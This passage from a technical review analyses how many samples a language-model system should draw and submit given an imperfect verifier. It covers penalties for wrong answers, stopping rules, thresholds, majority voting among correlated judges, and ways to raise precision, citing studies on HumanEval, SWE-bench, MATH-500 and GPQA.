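| 1 | 50% | 2 | 47 | 43 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 | 34 | 15 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 12 | −42 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | −212 |

When c is below 0.6, every attempt is worth making, because the expected gain outweighs the risk even on hard problems. At c = 0.7, the choice of n hardly matters, because two attempts score within 0.1 points of the best result and unlimited attempts score within one point of it. At c = 4, a second attempt turns a gain of 12 points into a loss of 4.

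Stroebl and colleagues used this model to calculate rewards for c between 0.7 and 2, and also found that the best n was at most 3. Their printed reward formula gives late attempts too much weight, which changes the size of the rewards. At c = 2, a second attempt lowers the reward by 3.8 points per 100 problems, but the printed formula gives a drop of 6.4. The best n stays the same because the error multiplies each attempt's gain or loss by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.

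The human checks by Rao and colleagues suggest how the rule might apply to mathematics. When the verifier first accepted a solution at the third or fourth attempt, 65% of the checked solutions were right, so those attempts are worthwhile up to c = 1.9. At the fifth to eighth attempts, 51% were right, which puts the break-even value of c at about 1. At c = 1.5, a system should therefore stop after four attempts. A sample of 100 solutions is too small to settle whether the later attempts are worthwhile at c = 1.

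### Setting the costs

Benchmarks usually give wrong answers and empty submissions the same score of zero, which means the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is 0. Stroebl and colleagues expect c to be much higher than 1 in some uses, such as security-sensitive code, but they give no evidence for its value in any real deployment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also notes that the right penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users.

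Leaving a problem unanswered may also carry a penalty, b. A correct answer is then worth 1 + b more than no answer, and a wrong answer is c − b worse than no answer, so the rule uses (c − b)/(1 + b) in place of c. For example, if c = 4 and b = 1, the rule uses 1.5.

Computation is another reason to stop sampling. Suppose we subtract d for the computation needed to draw and check each sample. Another attempt is then worth making only if tp − c × f(1 − p) exceeds d, where tp and f(1 − p) are averaged over the problems still unanswered. In the two-type model with c = 0.5, sampling without limit would be best if d were zero. But before subtracting d, the third attempt on an unanswered problem is worth 0.046 on average, so if d is 0.05, the system should stop after two attempts.

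The rule can stop too early if precision rises with later attempts. In an earlier example, the verifier made many mistakes on easy problems and none on hard ones. At c = 3, a single attempt per problem loses 10 points per 100 problems, but sampling without limit gains 33. When precision can rise, the best number of samples depends on the whole reward curve, because attempts that lower the reward may have to come before attempts that raise it.

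### The cost experiment on HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of penalizing wrong programs, using their 200 programs per task on HumanEval. The simulated system submitted the first program to pass the original tests within n attempts. A correct program earned 1, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on the penalty being tested, and a task with no passing program scored 0. They averaged the rewards over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs.

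At a cost of 4, the best n was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the cost was high enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks. The curves for GPT-4o were nearly flat, as expected for a model that solves most of the tasks on the first attempt.

When the penalty for a wrong answer was low, the best n varied much more between models. As noted earlier, precision falls more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, for unexplained reasons, so those two families take more attempts to reach the break-even level. A limit on attempts chosen for one model may therefore suit another poorly, even with the same tests and the same penalty.

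Anyone with a labelled pilot can repeat this calculation without shuffling. If the verifier accepted m of a problem's N samples, the chance that n randomly chosen samples include an accepted one comes from the earlier formula for estimating coverage, with m in place of the number of correct samples. Multiplying this chance by the average reward of the m accepted answers gives the expected reward on that problem. The best n is the one with the highest expected reward averaged over problems.

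The late part of such a curve depends on few problems. In the two-type model, the system submits its answer at the third attempt on only 7% of problems. A pilot of 100 problems would include about seven of these, too few to distinguish 42% precision from 50%. Drawing more samples on the same problems would not remove this uncertainty.

Wrong answers that the verifier accepts may also do harm when they are used as training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.7% with two samples per problem and 20.7% with 16, although the larger budget produced three times as many training pairs. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses that pass the verifier, but training on solutions that the model rarely produces could also explain it.

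### How strict to be with a given budget

With a scored verifier, the user chooses a threshold as well as a number of samples. Suppose first that wrong answers cost nothing. With one sample, any filter that rejects correct answers lowers success. With many samples, a stricter threshold usually helps. The table shows this for verifier A from the earlier example, with p = 20%:

| Samples | Accept everything | Accept middle and high scores | Accept only high scores |
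|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 37% | 32% |
| 20 | 20% | 37% | 52% |
| 100 | 20% | 37% | 83% |

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. The drop from 32.5% to 25.1% with one patch per issue came from rejecting patches that the judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct. Iyengar's planning method used half of the issues to choose among no filter and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It selected no filter for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

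On the other half of the issues, these choices were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the best choice in hindsight. Always using a threshold of 0.5 was 2.6 points worse, and never filtering was 3.6 points worse. A version of the planner that pooled the judge's error rates was 2.4 points worse, mainly because it chose too strict a threshold for 16 patches.

Submitting the highest-scoring of 16 patches beat the best of the three thresholds by 4.4 points. Top-score selection always submits something, which helps when an empty submission counts as a failure. With verifier A and ten samples, it is right 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the best threshold in the table.

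This advantage can disappear when the penalty for wrong answers is large enough. At c = 1 and ten samples, accepting only high scores from verifier A earns 26 points per 100 problems, while top-score selection earns about 1. When no sample gets a high score, top-score selection still submits an answer, which is more likely to be wrong than right.

The system should therefore never submit an answer whose score has a precision below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. A large sampling budget may justify a higher minimum, since the system can draw more samples to look for a better answer. Because the minimum applies to precision rather than to the score itself, a system using verifier B should accept middle scores and reject high ones, since that verifier gives its highest scores to correct and wrong answers equally often.

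### Stopping early and moving the budget

When the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the system can stop at the first accepted one without losing accuracy. In the two-type model, a system that does this with a cap of ten attempts draws an average of 1.8 samples per problem, but it has to generate them one at a time.

Stopping at the first accepted answer saves less when most problems never produce one. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, it used 5% to 25% less of the budget, with almost the same success rate. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. Choosing the next model and problem again after each rejection added no significant further gain.

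Iyengar notes that this policy does not account for the risk that a wrong acceptance ends the search. The extra attempts also go mostly to hard problems, where precision tends to be lower. In the two-type model at c = 2, it is best to leave the savings unused, because second attempts lose more than they gain.

Top-score selection can also stop early. With verifier A, a system can submit the first answer that gets a high score, or the highest-scoring of its ten samples if none does. It is still right 51% of the time but draws an average of 8.1 samples instead of ten.

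*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats the general case as a version of Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to sample until a score exceeds a fixed threshold, set where the expected improvement from one more sample equals its cost. For normally distributed scores, a cost of 0.1 standard deviations per sample gives a threshold 0.9 standard deviations above the mean and an average of 5.4 samples. Cutting the cost to 0.01 raises the threshold to 1.94 and the average to 38 samples.

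The system has to learn the distribution, and according to the paper, no single stopping policy comes within a fixed distance of the best one for every possible distribution. The rule also maximises the score rather than the chance of being right. A system should therefore convert scores to expected rewards before applying the rule. Otherwise, it may use little compute but select only answers that the verifier overrates.

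### Giving up on problems

The stopping rule can also identify problems that a system should not attempt. On a problem with known rates, sampling loses value on average if

p/(1 − p) < c × f/t

For c = 1 and f/t = 0.25, this excludes problems with p below 20%. In the two-type model, a system that could recognise the hard problems would skip them and sample the easy ones until the verifier accepted an answer. It would score 54 points per 100 problems, compared with 47 for the best system that treats all problems alike.

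Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tried this at Google with an agent that fixes software bugs. A language model read each bug report and predicted whether the agent could fix the bug, so that the agent could skip those it would probably fail on. A separate filter ran tests on the patches, then had a language model describe what a correct fix should do, without seeing the real fix, and judge each patch against that description.

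They evaluated the filters on 174 bugs reported by people, with 20 repair attempts per bug and hidden tests to define success. The last column is calculated from their success rates:

| Filter | Share of shown patches that were correct | Highest c at which showing patches pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.12 |
| Bugs only | 21% | 0.27 |
| Patches only | 29% | 0.41 |
| Both, moderate | 35% | 0.54 |
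| Both, strict | 53% | 1.13 |

If reviewing a bad patch wastes as much developer effort as a good patch saves, only the strict combination is worthwhile, though it offers patches for fewer bugs. The bug filter helped even alongside the patch filter, because it removed bugs for which the patch filter would have accepted wrong patches.

Giving up on a problem can help even if wrong answers carry no penalty, because it frees attempts for other problems. *Give Up to Get More*, from November 2026, starts with the case in which the number of attempts is fixed in advance and one correct sample is enough to solve a problem. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the tenth adds p(1 − p)⁹ to the chance of solving the problem. That is 3.9 percentage points at p = 10%, but only 0.9 points at p = 1% and 0.1 points at p = 50%. The best plan is therefore to use most attempts on problems of intermediate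 difficulty, and it may be best to use none on the hardest.

*Give Up to Get More* surveyed 221 papers and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. The best rule of this kind achieved at least half of the possible improvement over dividing attempts equally on benchmarks that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard benchmarks, even when it used the true single-shot accuracies.

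If a reliable verifier can confirm each success, the default is to attempt the unsolved problems in turn. Without information about individual problems, no policy in the experiments beat this by more than 0.3 points. The gains described earlier came from using a related model's past results, which raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% on MATH with Pythia-1.4B. The method, Thompson sampling, repeatedly draws a plausible success rate for each problem and attempts the problem with the highest rate.

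The gain disappeared when the rank correlation between past results and the model's true accuracies fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On an easier benchmark, relying fully on past results lost up to 4.2 points, because the system withheld attempts from hard problems it could have solved. Giving past results less weight largely removed this loss. It is therefore safer to check on a labelled pilot how well past results predict the model's accuracy before skipping any problems.

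A good allocation helps little if most accepted answers are wrong. *Give Up to Get More* tested a reward model, with its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, on GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 30% of the time. With an average of two attempts per question, taking the questions in turn yielded an accepted correct answer on 1.0% of them and an accepted wrong answer on 7.8%. At those rates, submitting the accepted answers is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.13.

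## Raising the limit with more or better verification

On a single problem, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are the model's odds of answering correctly, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the verifier's ratio t/f. Raising the limit therefore requires increasing that ratio or improving the model. The most obvious way to increase the ratio is to check each answer more than once, but how much this helps depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

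### Checks that must all pass

Suppose a second verifier also accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits only answers that pass both. If the two err independently, they both accept 81% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates rises from 9 to 81, and at p = 20% the limit rises from 69% to 95%.

Aksu proves that the ratios of any number of checks multiply in this way if the checks are independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one check's verdict gives no information about another's. The number of checks needed then grows only with the logarithm of the target odds. At p = 20%, a limit of 99% requires a combined ratio of 396, and three of these checks give 729.

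The stricter rule rejects more correct answers, so the system draws an average of 5.9 samples before accepting one, compared with 3.8 with a single check. The second check adds little computation because only the 26% of samples that pass the first check need it.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies this rule to written proofs. One version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof after any round that finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks.

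A majority vote is more lenient. With three independent checks like those above, a majority accepts 97% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 35 and a limit of 90%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that a majority of independent judges reduces false acceptances only if each judge accepts a wrong answer less than half the time.

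### Wrong answers that fool every check

Real checks are rarely independent, because a plausible wrong answer tends to fool all of them. Suppose 5% of wrong answers pass every check, and each of the others has a 5.3% chance of passing any one check. A single check still has f = 10%, but adding more checks now has a very different effect:

| Checks that must all pass | Limit if checks are independent | Limit if 5% of wrong answers fool every check |
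|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 75% |

The second check removes almost all the wrong answers that any check can catch. Each further check still rejects 10% of the remaining correct answers, so the limit starts to fall.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes the same floor for a group of critics. If the critics share a blind spot, the remaining errors cannot fall below the share of claims that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong claims in the blind spot. In the example, the floor is 80% × 5%, or 4% of all samples.

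### When a majority vote lowers the limit

Iyengar models shared mistakes by giving each answer its own probability q of being accepted. Separate calls to the verifier are independent once q is known. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with q = 75% on most calls and one with q = 5% on hardly any. The average of q is t over correct answers and f over wrong answers.

B(q) is the probability that a majority of k independent calls accepts an answer, where k is odd and q is the probability that a single call accepts it. Averaging B(q) over correct answers gives the new true-positive rate, Tₖ, and averaging it over wrong answers gives the new false-positive rate, Fₖ. As k grows, B(q) approaches 1 for answers with q above one half and 0 for those with q below it, so a majority vote reinforces the verdict that a single call is more likely to give. If every q is either 0 or 1, extra calls only repeat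 the first verdict.

With k calls, the limit is

pTₖ / (pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × Fₖ/Tₖ)

For a given p, this depends only on Fₖ/Tₖ, and it falls as that fraction rises. A majority of k calls therefore has a lower limit than a single call exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

The vote lowers the limit if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This condition does not involve p, so a better generator would not change whether voting helps if the acceptance rates stayed the same.

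In Iyengar's example, p is 40%. Of the wrong answers, 60% have q = 75% and 40% have q = 5%, so F₁ is 47%. With unlimited calls, a majority vote accepts all of the first group and none of the second, which raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 60%. Of the correct answers, 90% always pass and 10% never do, so their acceptance rate stays at 90%. Because wrong answers are accepted 1.28 times as often, the limit falls from 0.561 to 0.500.

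The counterexample keeps the same wrong answers but gives every correct answer q = 60%. With unlimited calls, the acceptance of correct answers rises from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67. The limit rises from 0.460 to 0.526, even though the verifier accepts more wrong answers than before. Most of that gain takes far more than nine calls:

| Calls | Majority, first example | Majority, counterexample |
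|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The voting rule matters as much as the number of calls. If all nine calls had to accept an answer, the limit in the first example would be 93%, because some correct answers always pass and no wrong answer does. In the counterexample it would be 13%, because the most convincing wrong answers pass more often than any correct answer. The share of calls that accept an answer is in effect a score. A majority vote requires a score above one half, while a unanimous vote requires the maximum score, so the limit then depends on which answers score highest.

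### Nine calls to eight judges

Iyengar tested majority voting with the eight judge models described earlier, using their recorded verdicts on answers to MATH-500 and GPQA. Each call went to a judge chosen at random from the eight, with repeats allowed.

On MATH-500, increasing the number of verifier calls from one to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The share of correct answers accepted rose by a smaller factor, 1.026, from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the limit calculated from the pooled rates fell. When calculated separately for each problem, the limit fell on 61% of problems, but its average barely changed. Measured accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples.

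A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of all wrong answers, the figure would have been about 15%. Shared mistakes limited the gain from voting, but so did the judges' f of 50.7%. Even if the judges had been independent, a majority vote would have accepted 52% of wrong answers and nearly all correct ones, which at p = 50% would raise the limit only from 65% to 66%.

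Iyengar tested only majority votes, but a stricter vote that required all three calls to accept an answer might have worked better. Iyengar's fitted values of q imply that this rule would accept about 85% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 5.5 instead of 1.8. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the same fit implies that six or more judges would accept only 21% of wrong answers.

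On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. The limit rose on 86% of the questions, and accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. According to the fitted model, the judges' verdicts on the same wrong answer were almost independent on GPQA, with a correlation below 2%, compared with about 7% on MATH-500.

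These comparisons hold the number of samples fixed, but extra judge calls use budget that could go to more samples. If a call uses as much of the budget as a sample, 16 units allow eight samples with one call per answer, but only one sample with nine. Under this condition, always making nine calls was on average 3.8 points worse on GPQA than the best choice in hindsight, while always making one call was 2.6 points worse. On MATH-500, the losses were 1.7 points for nine calls and 0.1 for one.

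### How much a larger panel adds

Using judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones is

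k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this is 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/φ, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Standard ways of combining votes, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

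Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Jev, a decision model, was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the labels may be wrong, which would also make the judges appear to share mistakes.

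Combining scores instead of counting votes does not reliably help either. In the earlier comparison, Weaver's combined score did much better than the judges on MATH-500 but worse than a single judge call on GPQA. *FUSE* (2026) argues that earlier ways of combining verifiers either need labelled answers or ignore the verifiers' different abilities and shared errors. It proposes a method that needs no labels. A user would still need some labels to find out whether a combined score does better or worse than a judge on their problems.

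### Solving the problem again as a check

A model that solves the problem without seeing the candidate cannot be misled by the candidate's reasoning. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared this kind of check with others on 12 answers per problem from Qwen3-235B. Four models from different companies, including the generator, each solved the problem once, and their most common answer determined which candidate to select. The table gives the accuracy of each method, with the share of problems that had a correct candidate in the last column:

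| Benchmark | Majority vote of the 12 | Generator scores its own answers | Agreement between models | Correct answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

Agreement between models is a useful check when correct answers match and wrong answers differ. It fails without warning when every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calculates the chance of this as the probability that all M models are wrong, multiplied by hᴹ, where h is the chance that a wrong model gives the most likely wrong answer. For four models that are each right half the time, with h = 50%, the chance is 0.4% if their errors are independent and 1.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

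In the experiments, the models never all gave the same wrong answer on an AIME problem, but they did on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question. Liu attributes the 14% to the multiple-choice format, but GPQA is also multiple-choice and has fewer options per question, which should make chance agreement more common.

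Part of the improvement comes from adding other capable solvers. On AIME 2024, the panel's own consensus answer was right on 70% of the problems, while the generator's 12 answers included a correct one on only 57%, so submitting the panel's answer directly would have done better than using it to choose among the candidates.

### Varying the verifier's strength directly

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, controlled the false-positive rate directly. They took 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved on some attempts but fewer than 70%. For each problem, they built verifiers that rejected about 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's wrong programs. They also used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests and both together as verifiers. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set.

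Drawing more samples from the model helped mainly when the verifier was strong. The limit formula shows why. At p = 20% and t = 100%, the limit is only 25% if the verifier rejects 25% of wrong programs, 33% if it rejects 50%, and 50% if it rejects 75%. Most of the possible improvement comes from rejecting the last quarter of wrong programs, which raises the limit from 50% to 100%.

The number of tests is a poor measure of a verifier's strength. The verifiers that rejected 25% of wrong programs used 1.3 tests on average, and those that rejected 75% used 1.5. Yoshiyama and colleagues measured strength as the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test, because a new test helps only if it catches wrong programs that pass all the existing ones.

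### Spending more on each check

Extra computation can also go into making a single check more thorough. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this with a simple model in which the false-positive rate falls as a power of the computation w spent on each check:

f(w) = f₀ × (w/w₀)^(−a)

Here f₀ is the rate at a reference cost w₀, and a describes how quickly extra effort reduces it. Their model covers systems that search for new discoveries, but it also applies to a single problem if p is the chance that a sample is correct. They minimise the cost of generating and checking a sample divided by tp − f(1 − p), which is the expected reward per sample when a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If generation costs g and checking is much cheaper, the best amount to spend on a check is approximately

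w = (a × f₀ × w₀^a × g × (1 − p)/(tp))^(1/(a + 1))

Suppose generating a sample takes 100 units of effort, a 1-unit check has f = 10% and t = 90%, and doubling the effort per check halves f, so a = 1. The formula then gives a best effort of about 7 units per check at p = 20% and 23 units at p = 2%. More careful checking is worthwhile when correct answers are rare, because wrong answers then make up more of what the verifier accepts.

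On the harder problem, where p is 2% rather than 20%, the largest f that keeps the same precision is 12 times smaller. Reaching it takes 12 times as much computation per check if a = 1, and 150 times as much if a = 0.5.

Avestimehr and colleagues call the model stylized and do not fit it to a real verifier. The model also allows f to fall towards zero, which cannot happen if some wrong answers pass the check however long it runs. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 checks per answer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their results show that heavy checking can improve accuracy in practice. They also found that comparing answers with each other helps locate errors, so part of the gain came from using a different kind of check.

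### Improving the generator instead

Raising p increases the odds of a correct answer even if the verifier stays the same. Adding a second generator is one way to do this, but generators tend to struggle with the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two would have added 5 points if they had failed independently, but it added only 1.6.

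Yoshiyama and colleagues instead trained the generator for each target problem. One copy of Qwen3-8B wrote related practice problems with tests, and another learned to solve them, without using the target problem's verifier. With no verifier, the share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points. The same increase from p = 20% would multiply the odds of a correct program by 4.9. With the earlier verifier (t = 90%, f = 10%), the limit would rise from 69% to 92% if the trained model's mistakes were no harder to catch.

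The training takes a lot of computation, about 19,000 attempts at practice problems for each target problem, although most of the improvement came in the first fifth of the run. It also needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. On the nine problems where Qwen3-8B was right at most 10% of the time, training made almost no difference. With the strongest verifiers, the original model did slightly better on those problems, because the verifiers could pick out its rare correct programs.
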